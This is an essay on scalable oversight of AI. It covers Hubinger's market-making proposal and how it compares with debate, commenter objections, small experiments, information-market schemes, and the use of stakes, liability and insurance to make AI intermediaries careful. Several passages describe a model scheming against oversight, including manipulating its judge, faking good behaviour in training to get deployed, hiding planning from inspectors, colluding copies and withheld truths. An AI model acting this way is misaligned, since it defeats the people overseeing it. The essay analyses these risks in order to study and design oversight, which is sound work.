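Researchers could measure how well AI supervisors did because they already knew the right answers. People who oversee a model that knows more than they do may not know them. An engineer might read a model's case for shipping a software change and have no way to tell whether the reasoning is sound. Scalable oversight refers to methods people use to judge the work of AI systems that know more or can do more than they can.

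One well-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes an alternative in which one model predicts what the person will believe after hearing the arguments, and another looks for arguments that would change that prediction.

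### Predicting where a person will end up

The predicting model acts as a market maker, because its prediction serves as a price. The other model acts as a trader. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a software change is safe. Training works like this:

1. The market maker gives the probability that the engineer will finally say the change is safe.
2. The trader writes the argument that would move that probability furthest, in either direction.
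3. The market maker reads the argument and revises its prediction.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction stops changing or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.
5. The engineer reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, *h*.

A training algorithm then adjusts both models to reduce their losses. If *p*ₜ is the market maker's prediction at step *t*, the losses for that step are:

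- Market maker: −*h* ln *p*ₜ − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)
- Trader: −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

The market maker's loss is the expected logarithmic penalty, calculated with the engineer's final belief, *h*, in place of the outcome. This loss is smallest when the market maker's prediction equals *h*. The trader's loss falls as its argument moves the prediction further.

For example, the market maker starts at 0.80. The trader points out that the change removes a check on the length of an input, and the prediction drops to 0.30. The trader then points out that another part of the program already makes that check, and the prediction rises to 0.70. No further argument changes the prediction, and the engineer also settles on 0.70. The market maker's losses for its three predictions are 0.64, 0.95 and 0.61, and the trader's losses for its two arguments are −0.5 and −0.4.

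Training penalizes errors in all of the market maker's predictions, including the first, so it learns to predict 0.70 immediately. After training, the company discards the trader and asks only the market maker questions. If training has worked, the engineer gets the answer they would have reached after hearing every relevant argument, without having to read any.

Hubinger also describes a version for open-ended questions, in which the market maker predicts the whole text of the person's final answer. The trader earns more when the market maker's old prediction is a worse forecast of its new one.

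The market maker holds no money. Training penalises it for mispredicting the engineer's conclusion, but nothing penalises it once the company starts using it. Even in training, it is not penalised for correctly predicting a wrong conclusion. A bookmaker who misprices a football match loses money when the match ends, but the market maker loses nothing if shipping the change turns out badly.

### The market analogy

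Hubinger arrived at the idea by imagining a trader who can change the odds of the event it bets on. Suppose a contract costs $0.80 and pays $1 if the engineer finally says "safe". A trader has $10 and an argument that would cut the probability of that answer to 0.30. It buys 50 "unsafe" contracts at $0.20 each, makes its argument, and expects to collect 50 × 0.70 = $35. If its argument would instead raise the probability to 0.95, it could buy only 12.5 "safe" contracts and would expect to collect about $11.90.

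In general, a trader with a budget *B* who faces a price *p* and can move the probability to *a* expects to collect

*B* × max(*a*/*p*, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)).

This grows as *a* moves away from *p* in either direction. If the price holds steady while such traders look for profits, it must already reflect every argument they could make, including those nobody has made.

The training procedure only approximates this. It stops after a limited number of rounds, and it rewards the trader for how far the price moves, regardless of where it started. An LMSR sets the price by formula, but here the market maker moves it by its own judgment. A bookmaker has the same discretion but also has money at stake, which this market maker does not.

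### Why both models must look only one step ahead

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each minimizes only its loss at the current step. The requirement addresses a problem with Katja Grace's older proposal to pay a liar whenever their evidence changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme would fail because a liar who plans ahead can earn more by splitting the evidence into tiny pieces.

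Suppose four findings suggest that the change is safe and four suggest that it isn't. Each one changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the market maker starts at 0.50 and takes every argument at face value. A myopic trader presents all four warnings at once, which moves the prediction to 0.004, and then all four reassurances, which move it back to 0.50. Its two shifts add up to 0.99. A trader that plans ahead alternates warnings and reassurances, starting with a warning, so the prediction swings between 0.50 and 0.20 and the eight shifts add up to 2.4. If the procedure stopped after seven rounds, the engineer would have seen one more warning than reassurance and would end up at 0.20 instead of 0.50.

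A market maker that planned ahead could be worse, because it could make its own predictions come true. One commenter on the post imagined it telling the person to run out of the room. The person would never read the trader's next argument, so the prediction would stay stable. A model that cared about the future might also behave well throughout training so that the company would deploy it, and then pursue some other goal.

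To guard against this, Hubinger would add a term to each model's loss that rises with the estimated probability that the model is planning ahead. A person would make this estimate with help from the market maker. Since the market maker would be helping to inspect itself, the person would have to catch any planning early, before the model became good at hiding it. Hubinger expects the inspection to be easier than in debate, because any planning across steps is a warning sign in market making. A debater has to plan across a whole debate, so an inspector must work out whether its plans extend any further.

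The proposal also includes a defence against lies. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the trader that wrote it, and later traders can question that copy or examine its internal workings. If a lie moves the prediction from 0.80 to 0.30, a later trader can expose it, move the prediction back, and earn 0.5 for doing so. In time the market maker should learn that such lies are always exposed, and stop reacting to them. This works only for lies that a later trader can detect and a person can understand.

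### Stable is not the same as true

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, was the main critic in the post's comments. Shah liked the simplicity of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind, but noted, crediting another commenter, Ofer, that a belief can be stable without being correct.

Another comment described how this could happen at the first step. The trader finds an argument that pushes the person to an extreme answer and persuades them to ignore everything that follows. The trader gets the largest possible reward, the market maker learns to predict the extreme answer, and nothing in training corrects either of them. The commenter acknowledged that the same trick would work in a debate.

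Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. Hubinger still thought, without much confidence, that market making would handle such arguments better than debate. In a debate, the person hears the best case for two answers, but in market making a trader can argue for any answer that would surprise the market maker.

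Another objection concerned questions that take people a very long time to settle. A commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people are still arguing about centuries later. If training always stopped after, say, ten rounds, the market maker would learn to predict what the person thinks after ten rounds, and on a question like this the person's answer at that point could be almost arbitrary. Hubinger would train only on questions where beliefs settle, but could not say what the model would then do with a question that takes far longer. The hardest decisions, where people would most want help, probably involve such questions.

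### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Shah's most technical objection was that market making achieves less with a person's limited attention than debate does. The comparison uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. It represents the person as a program that has to finish in a reasonable time. Such a program can check the answer to any problem in the class NP if it is given a short proof. The class PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

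Shah placed market making in NP and debate in PSPACE. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they have read. In a debate, they only have to judge which of two arguments is better, and the debaters can take them directly to the point in dispute.

Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. A debater who claims the total is 5,000 must also give a total for each half of the list, perhaps 2,600 and 2,400. The person checks that these add up to 5,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong total for the next round. After ten rounds the debaters are arguing about a single number, which the person can look up. In market making, the person has no reason to believe the trader's figure for half the list,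 so they would need to see all 1,023 additions.

Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the market maker's own predictions. The person would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a single number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is the market maker's prediction for the first half plus its prediction for the second half.

A fully trained market maker gets individual numbers right, because the trader could profit by pointing to any error. Its predictions for pairs must then be right too, because the trader could otherwise profit by adding two correct predictions. The same reasoning extends to lists of four, eight and eventually 1,024, so the market maker would give the right total without any further arguments. Hubinger suggested that this approach could in principle reach every problem that a computer can solve, a range well beyond that of debate.

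This reply requires the person to trust predictions they can't check. Shah pointed out that two wrong predictions could then support each other. For example, the trader might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. The circularity is easy to spot here, but with long enough equations a person could check each step of algebra and still miss that the two claims have no support except each other.

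Adding a list avoids the circle because each argument depends only on shorter lists. Hubinger believed that a person could in principle always insist on arguments that avoid circles this way. Shah doubted that a person could manage this in practice, but found it plausible that some other argument would always break the circle. Another commenter thought that correct answers would tend to spread upwards from simple cases, because a direct calculation is more convincing than a roundabout one, but conceded that this makes less sense when it isn't clear which cases are simpler. The question "Is this change safe?" doesn't break down into simpler cases as neatly as a sum does. An engineer might argue in a circle that one component is safe because a second checks its inputs, and that the second is safe because the first never sends it anything dangerous.

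Debate works somewhat better against circular arguments, because the opponent can follow the chain of reasons and show that it returns to where it began. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. One commenter suggested deducting part of a debater's score each time they expand a claim, so that a debater whose reasons never reach a firm basis would accumulate deductions and lose.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the market maker gets each addition right 99.9% of the time when the numbers it adds are correct. If its errors are independent and never cancel, all 1,023 additions will be right only 36% of the time. A commenter raised this as a general problem. The proof assumes perfect training, and a trader who presents the correct total may not earn a reward if the predictions it must cite are wrong.

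### Would training get there?

Even if a correct and stable answer exists, the two models may never reach it. Shah gave the example of a row of flipped coins. The person wants to know how many landed heads but can look at only one coin at a time. They estimate the total as the heads seen so far plus half the unseen coins.

Suppose there are 100 coins, 60 of them heads, and the trader reveals ten at random, of which six are heads. The person estimates 6 + 45 = 51 heads, counting half of the 90 hidden coins as heads. The market maker can see every coin, but training would penalise it for giving the correct answer, 60, because the person's final estimate is 51.

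More rounds might not solve the problem. If the trader always revealed every coin, the market maker could say 60 from the start and nothing would shift that estimate, so the trader would earn no reward. The trader does better by revealing some coins at random and sometimes saying nothing, because the market maker then can't predict the person's final estimate. Debate has an advantage here because one debater's gain is the other's loss, and Shah expected models trained against each other in such a game to reach an equilibrium.

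Hubinger replied that a trader that randomises to stay unpredictable to the market maker is not myopic in the required sense, because a properly myopic trader takes the market maker as given and makes the best argument available. Shah answered that ordinary training would not produce that kind of trader. Hubinger agreed that training would need an extra constraint, and said that whether the suggested one would work "is still pretty unknown". Shah's objection therefore stands, because it was about whether anyone could train the right two models, and Hubinger's reply only describes how they would behave.

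### Experiments without the person

Few researchers have pursued the idea. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists only three posts, including the original. For a 2024 course, Holmes built a small working version, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and showed that freely available models could play both parts. Holmes did not implement the training or test whether the method gives better answers.

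Gho and colleagues ran a larger experiment in November 2025, though they mistakenly credit the proposal to Holmes. One language model played both the market maker and the trader, with no human participant and no training. The market maker gave a claim and its reasons with each probability. The trader then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible, under instructions not to make anything up. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgments.

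The researchers tested 16 models on five sets of questions with two possible answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains moral dilemmas from online advice forums. The last two sets come from a collection called ETHICS and test basic moral intuitions and ideas of fairness. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed between a model's first and last judgments, for eight of the models. In most of the names, the number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

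| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS: intuitions | ETHICS: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | −1.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen 235B | +5.7 | +13.0 | +6.2 | +6.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama 8B | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Llama 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
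| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.5 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test, but most of the large gains came from Qwen models. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on every test, while GPT-OSS-20B got worse on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't follow the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this explanation, but the Llama results don't. The 70B Llama model made by far the largest gain in its family on TruthfulQA, and the 8B model got slightly worse.

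A model's own first answer is a weak baseline because, by its last answer, the model had produced three to ten judgments and read two to nine arguments. A fair comparison would give a simpler method the same computation. Gho and colleagues did not compare market making with a vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate between copies of a model also beat a single answer, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers.

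Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate. They don't include a table of these results or say how much computation either method used. They also note that in some configurations, debate improved more over its starting accuracy than market making did.

The experiment differs greatly from Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained the market maker to anticipate arguments, so it may have just given in to persuasive ones. Its final answer could also be stable only because the trader, a copy of the same model, had the same blind spots and ran out of arguments. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they used identical models and assumed good faith on both sides. Since neither side knew more than the other, the results cannot show whether market making helps a weaker judge oversee a stronger model.

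### A seller who leaves out the correction

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats oversight as a problem of buying information. The seller knows more than the buyer, so the buyer can't easily tell what the information is worth. An earlier system, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the information on the buyer's behalf before deciding whether to pay. But the model may still not know another fact that would change the information's value.

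In the paper's example, an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller knows one fact that raises the probability to 0.4 and a second that then lowers it to 0.2. The event might be that a software change contains a serious fault. The first fact could be that a scanning tool has flagged the change, and the second that this tool often flags harmless code of the same kind.

Suppose the buyer pays for the expected improvement in its logarithmic score, judged by what it believes after reading the information. If the seller reveals only the warning, the buyer thinks that moving from 0.1 to 0.4 has improved its expected score by

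0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

If the seller reveals both facts, the buyer moves from 0.1 to 0.2 and values the improvement at 0.04. The seller therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the correction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the gains as ln 4 and ln 2, which apply only if the event happens, so their figures understate the seller's incentive to omit it. The half-truth also leaves the buyer worse off than no information would, because if the real probability is 0.2, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the buyer's expected score by 0.05.

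Their first remedy is the recursive inspection protocol. Before paying for the warning, the buyer's language model can return to the market for information on whether the warning is worth buying. Another seller can then offer the tool's record of false alarms. The model can seek information on that offer in the same way, and so on down to a fixed depth. It makes the deepest decision first and works back up to the original question.

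The buyer has to remember what it learns while deciding which information to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a buyer choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another offers the information that rice is unhealthy. When the buyer asks for help choosing between these offers, a third seller adds that boiling removes the toxins. The buyer can then boil the legumes, which is the best of the three options, but it would have to settle for the rice if it used this fact only to decide which offers to accept and then forgot it.

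Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer using this protocol can expect, before the offers arrive, to do at least as well as with any other protocol that follows the same rules about which information each decision may use. The buyer may still pay for facts that it turns out not to need. The proof assumes an ideal buyer that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but in practice a language model makes the decisions. The researchers have built a working server for the protocol but report no test of whether the protocol leads to better decisions.

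### Paying each argument for what it finally adds

The inspection protocol suits sellers who already have the information and can retrieve it easily. For training an AI model, where each new argument takes computation, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a marginal-value reward. Copies of the model take turns adding information or passing. After each turn, the procedure records what the person would decide at that point. When the copies have nothing more to add, the person uses everything they now know to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, minus the computation it took.

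The table applies both ways of paying to the scanning example, ignoring costs. If one copy gives only the warning, another can then give the correction.

| Contribution | Reward judged on first reading | Reward judged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Correction, after the warning | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Both facts together | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The copy that goes first now does better by giving both facts, because if it gave only the warning, it would lose once another copy corrected it. An LMSR also pays traders for improving on the previous forecast's logarithmic score, but it scores forecasts against the outcome, while this method scores them against the person's final belief.

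Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this as a generalisation of Hubinger's proposal to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts, but the two schemes reward arguments differently. Hubinger's trader earns a reward for any movement in the market maker's prediction, helpful or not. If the market maker took each fact at face value, the warning alone would earn 0.3 and both facts together only 0.1. Hubinger relies on the market maker learning to expect the correction and therefore not moving, whereas the marginal-value reward penalises the misleading argument itself.

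The number of turns has to stay open. If the copies knew that only three of them would speak, they could collude to raise their total reward, since one copy's gain need not be another's loss. The possibility that another copy will expose them is supposed to prevent this. In theory, the first copy then chooses the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably overturn, and all the others pass.

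However, the first copy may hold back true information if defending it would cost too much. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a case in which a person starts out preferring the wrong one of two options, and the right one is worth 1 unit more. Two facts cost little to produce. The first points to the right option, and the second seems to refute the first. A third fact shows that the refutation is mistaken, but that fact costs 100 units to produce. No copy will spend 100 units to gain 1, so the first copy expects the refutation to stand. It therefore says nothing, and the person keeps the wrong option.

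A software company could lose a correct warning in this way if a plausible excuse were easy to produce and a proof of the fault were hard to produce. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the harm from such silence never exceeds some measure of the effort needed to defend the truth, but they have not yet proved it.

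## How large must a stake be to make an intermediary careful?

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's scheme, a model stays silent when defending the truth would cost more than it earns. Similarly, an intermediary with a stake will check an answer only if the check costs less than the losses it prevents.

### The basic condition

Suppose an intermediary can approve a software change after a quick look or after a proper check. The check costs *c* and cuts its chance of being wrong from *e* to *e*′. The company discovers a wrong answer with probability *d*, and the intermediary then forfeits its stake, *S*. It expects to lose *edS* without the check and *c* + *e*′*dS* with it. A risk-neutral intermediary, one that cares only about its average gain or loss, therefore checks only if

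*S* > *c*/(*d*(*e* − *e*′)).

If the check costs $2 and cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and half of all errors come to light, the stake must exceed 2/(0.5 × 0.08) = $50. It has to be much larger when errors are hard to detect:

| Errors that come to light | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $25 |
| 50% | $50 |
| 10% | $250 |
| 1% | $2,500 |

A more accurate intermediary also needs a larger stake. If a quick look is wrong only 1% of the time and the check cuts that to 0.2%, the check prevents a tenth as many errors, and the threshold rises from $50 to $500.

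At those lower error rates, though, a $2 check is worth its cost to the company only if each error does more than $250 of damage. The company can get the intermediary to make the same choice it would by setting the stake at the damage an error causes divided by *d*. If an error does $1,000 of damage and half of errors are discovered, the stake should be $2,000.

That remedy works only if the intermediary has $2,000. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that legal scholars had treated escaping detection and being unable to pay as one problem, and propose separating them. A larger stake makes up for poor detection, but only up to the amount the intermediary can pay.

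### When the harm exceeds the stake

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. In Shavell's model, a party that must pay for any accident it causes takes no care if it has very little money, and takes more care as its assets grow.

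A small stake can make a reckless approval profitable. Suppose the company pays the intermediary $5 for each change it approves, and the intermediary has $20 at stake. It thinks a particular change has a 30% chance of failing, which would cost the company $10,000. The company traces half of such failures back to the approval. By approving the change, the intermediary expects to make

5 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = $2,

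while the company expects to lose $3,000. The intermediary would approve any change that was more likely to work than to fail. If it had to pay the full $10,000, it would expect to lose $1,495 and would refuse. Even a much larger stake would leave some bad approvals profitable. To make the intermediary turn down a change with a 1% chance of failing, which still costs the company $100 on average, the stake would have to exceed $1,000.

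The intermediary also needs a separate stake for each open decision. Suppose a single stake of $60 covers 100 approvals that all settle together, and the intermediary forfeits the whole stake when the first error is discovered. At the original error rates, the intermediary has a 99% chance of losing its stake if it checks nothing and a 63% chance if it checks everything. Checking everything costs $200 and reduces its expected loss by only about $22, so it checks nothing.

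Shavell also considers a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it failed to take proper care. This gives a stronger incentive, because taking care removes the liability. If the intermediary in the first example kept its stake whenever it could prove that it had run the check, the threshold would fall from $50 to $40. The rule helps much more when checks are unreliable. If the check cut the error rate only from 10% to 8%, the threshold would be $200 under the ordinary rule and still $40 under the negligence rule.

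But the company has to be able to verify the check. It can easily confirm that a model ran a set of tests, but not that the model read the code attentively. And if the company can verify a check, it could require that check and do without the stake.

### Who bears the loss?

The formula assumes that the same party chooses the answer, pays for the check and minds losing the stake. With an AI intermediary, these can be different parties.

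Developers can penalise a model for wrong answers during training. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, penalties taught the small networks that chose the wagers when to hold back, but the models that answered the questions did not change. After training, a model no longer faces the penalty and has only the habits it learned. Those habits could be careless if training rarely caught errors, since skipping checks would then have earned a better score. No published experiment appears to have measured how the size of a training penalty affects how carefully a model checks its work once it is in use.

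An AI agent can also hold its own balance. Very little evidence suggests that this makes it more careful, since the small accuracy gain in Todasco's betting pilot could have been chance. There is no obvious reason for losses to change a model's behavior unless it was trained or instructed to pursue a higher balance, and an operator can replace a bankrupt agent with a new copy. Balances could still be useful even if they don't make agents more careful, because they can shift influence away from inaccurate agents.

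The operator, the company that runs the model, can lose money and can respond by buying better checks or switching models. Shavell recommends extending liability to parties like this, who have assets and can control whoever causes the harm. Contracts often limit this liability. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a customer that spent $6,000 in a year could recover at most $6,000 for a failure that cost it $1 million. Leading AI suppliers protect customers against some copyright and other intellectual-property claims, but not against most other losses.

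Governments could change who pays through legal liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects conflict over who will pay. Liability gives an operator a reason to make its AI systems more careful, but no one has directly measured how much difference it makes.

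### What happened with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when an intermediary earns money from the people it judges and loses little when it is wrong. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have charged mainly the borrowers, who want high grades and can switch to another agency.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006. Investors bore most of the losses. American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech, and a securities rule exempted the agencies from the liability that other experts faced for statements in a prospectus.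 Standard & Poor's eventually agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a 2015 settlement, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017.

The formula helps explain why the source of the fee matters. If the company pays the intermediary a fee *f* only for approvals, every fault that a check uncovers costs the intermediary *f*. The stake then has to exceed

*c*/(*d*(*e* − *e*′)) + *f*/*d*.

In the original example, a $5 approval fee raises the threshold from $50 to $60, and a $100 fee raises it to $250. The company can avoid this increase by paying the same fee whatever the answer.

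The agencies had bad incentives, but their models also underestimated how many mortgages could default at once if house prices fell across the country. An agency with a great deal to lose might have made the same mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a similar arrangement, in which AI developers would hire outside organisations to verify their systems. Nobody in that arrangement would lose money if the verifier were wrong. The article offers American car insurers as a better example. They fund an institute that rates cars for safety, and because they pay for crashes, they want the ratings to be accurate.

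### Insurance for AI harms

An insurer resembles a bookmaker because it prices an uncertain event and pays if the event happens. Munich Re's aiSure is probably the closest existing product to a staked judgment about an AI model. According to Allen, the insurer and its customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and the insurer pays if the system misses it. Munich Re has covered a mortgage-screening tool this way after evaluating the tool.

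Insurance can also make the customer less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If an intermediary fully insured its stake and the premium didn't depend on whether it ran checks, it would have no financial reason to run any. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full insurance removes all care if insurers cannot observe that care, and produces the right amount if they can. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer must pay, is a partial remedy. In the original example, an intermediary with a $500 stake would still run the check if its deductible were more than $50.

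*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, concludes that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where a catastrophe would harm people other than a firm's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent such catastrophes.

Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers careful. Allen credits them with enforcing much of America's fire and workplace safety, but also describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. An insurer has money at stake in a customer's mistakes, but it also needs a way to see what the customer is doing and a reason not to undercut its rivals.

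Insurers have so far moved both toward and away from covering AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites a late 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests.

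A filing gives insurers the option to exclude AI, but not all will use it. AIG said it had no plans to. Insurers that cover cyberattacks are mostly clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But some are discussing exclusions for cases where an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision. Such an exclusion could apply to a supervisor that wrongly approved a software change.

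Specialist insurers have begun selling cover for AI. Allen reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that the policy covers, among other things, agents that act without a required approval or produce inaccurate output.

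These limits would cover many routine mistakes but are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025 while facing claims for billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. According to Allen, insurers hesitate to offer more mainly because they have little data on how often AI systems cause losses or how large those losses are, and because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An insurer that covered a thousand companies using the same AI supervisor could face claims from all of them if that supervisor failed.

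Some scholars doubt that the insurance market needs help. Allen notes that the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect specialist AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did, and that they point out existing policies already pay some AI claims.

### A fee in place of a stake

No stake can make a company pay for a disaster that destroys the company, or one that also destroys the courts and insurers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes charging developers before any disaster happens. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect the expected harm from disasters, so it would affect the developer's decisions even if nobody could collect damages afterwards.

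The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the panel to choose a particular estimate of the risk and 30% choose it, that answer earns a reward. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. The government could pay them without waiting for a disaster to show who was right.

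Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, making most respondents independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes. These safeguards address lying more than shared mistakes, since experts who all underestimated a danger could still earn rewards for agreeing.

The fee would also have to fall when a developer took precautions. American nuclear plants paid fees for government cover based on their power output, and Trout criticises these fees for giving operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Unless the experts also consider each developer's safety measures, this fee would have a similar weakness, because it would discourage large training runs without making them safer.

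Other proposals would spread the largest losses among private parties. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes an insurer that the leading AI companies would own jointly. A proposal in Lawfare would make those companies share any catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay, giving each a reason to monitor the others. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. All three would put more capital behind AI systems than one company could, but none has been tried with AI developers.

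### What accountability costs

Even a modest stake ties up money until the question is settled. Suppose the company ships 100 changes a day and waits thirty days to see whether each one fails. About 3,000 stakes are then outstanding at any time. At $50 each, they tie up $150,000 of the intermediary's money. If the intermediary could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, each stake costs it about $0.41. But if only 1% of errors are discovered, each stake has to be $2,500. The total rises to $7.5 million, and the cost per change rises to about $20.50, ten times the cost of the check.

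Few intermediaries could afford a $7.5 million stake, and those that could would not necessarily be the most accurate. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) warns that asset requirements can keep out parties that should take part. In an earlier paper, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring every operator to own $2 million would exclude some who could pay the $100,000 and would run the plant with reasonable care. Similarly, a small firm with an unusually good code-checking model might be unable to post $7.5 million. Excluding it would deprive the company of a source of independent judgment, which is already scarce among AI models.

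Intermediaries that remain will charge for the risk they take. With a $50 stake, an intermediary needs at least $2.91 to review a routine change: $2.00 for the check, $0.50 for expected forfeits and $0.41 for tying up its money. For a hard change that it would still get wrong 30% of the time after checking, it needs $9.91. If the company pays a flat $3 per review, the intermediary will accept the routine changes and decline the hard ones, which the company most needs help with. Bookmakers protect themselves similarly by limiting bets from customers who know more than they do.

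An intermediary that must give an answer can still play it safe by recommending that the company hold back every doubtful change. It loses nothing by doing so if the company never learns whether those changes would have worked.

The rating agencies showed such caution in July 2010, when Congress removed their exemption from liability for ratings in a prospectus. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Federal rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many bonds backed by loans, so issuers could not sell those bonds to the public. Within days, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let issuers leave the ratings out, and the agencies went on rating bonds without the new liability.

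## Who settles the question, and how can the result be corrupted?

A stake gives an intermediary a reason to be careful only if someone later decides which answers were wrong. Whoever makes that decision also decides who loses money, so a company that relies on stakes needs to know how reliable the decision is and how much it would cost to buy.

Some AI judgments are much easier to settle than others:

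| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computer check | Whether a mathematical proof is valid | The check may cover less than the company cares about |
| Later event | Whether engineers have to reverse a software change within thirty days | The answer comes late, and never comes for changes the company held back |
| Expert review | Whether a model missed a risky clause in a contract | Experts are expensive and can miss the same clause |
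| None | Whether a rejected design would have been better than the one the company built | Nobody can find out |

A computer check leaves the least room for argument, but people can still tamper with what it measures. For example, some prediction markets settle automatically on the price of a cryptocurrency. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on traders who manipulate such markets by moving that price just before settlement.

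### Auditing a random sample

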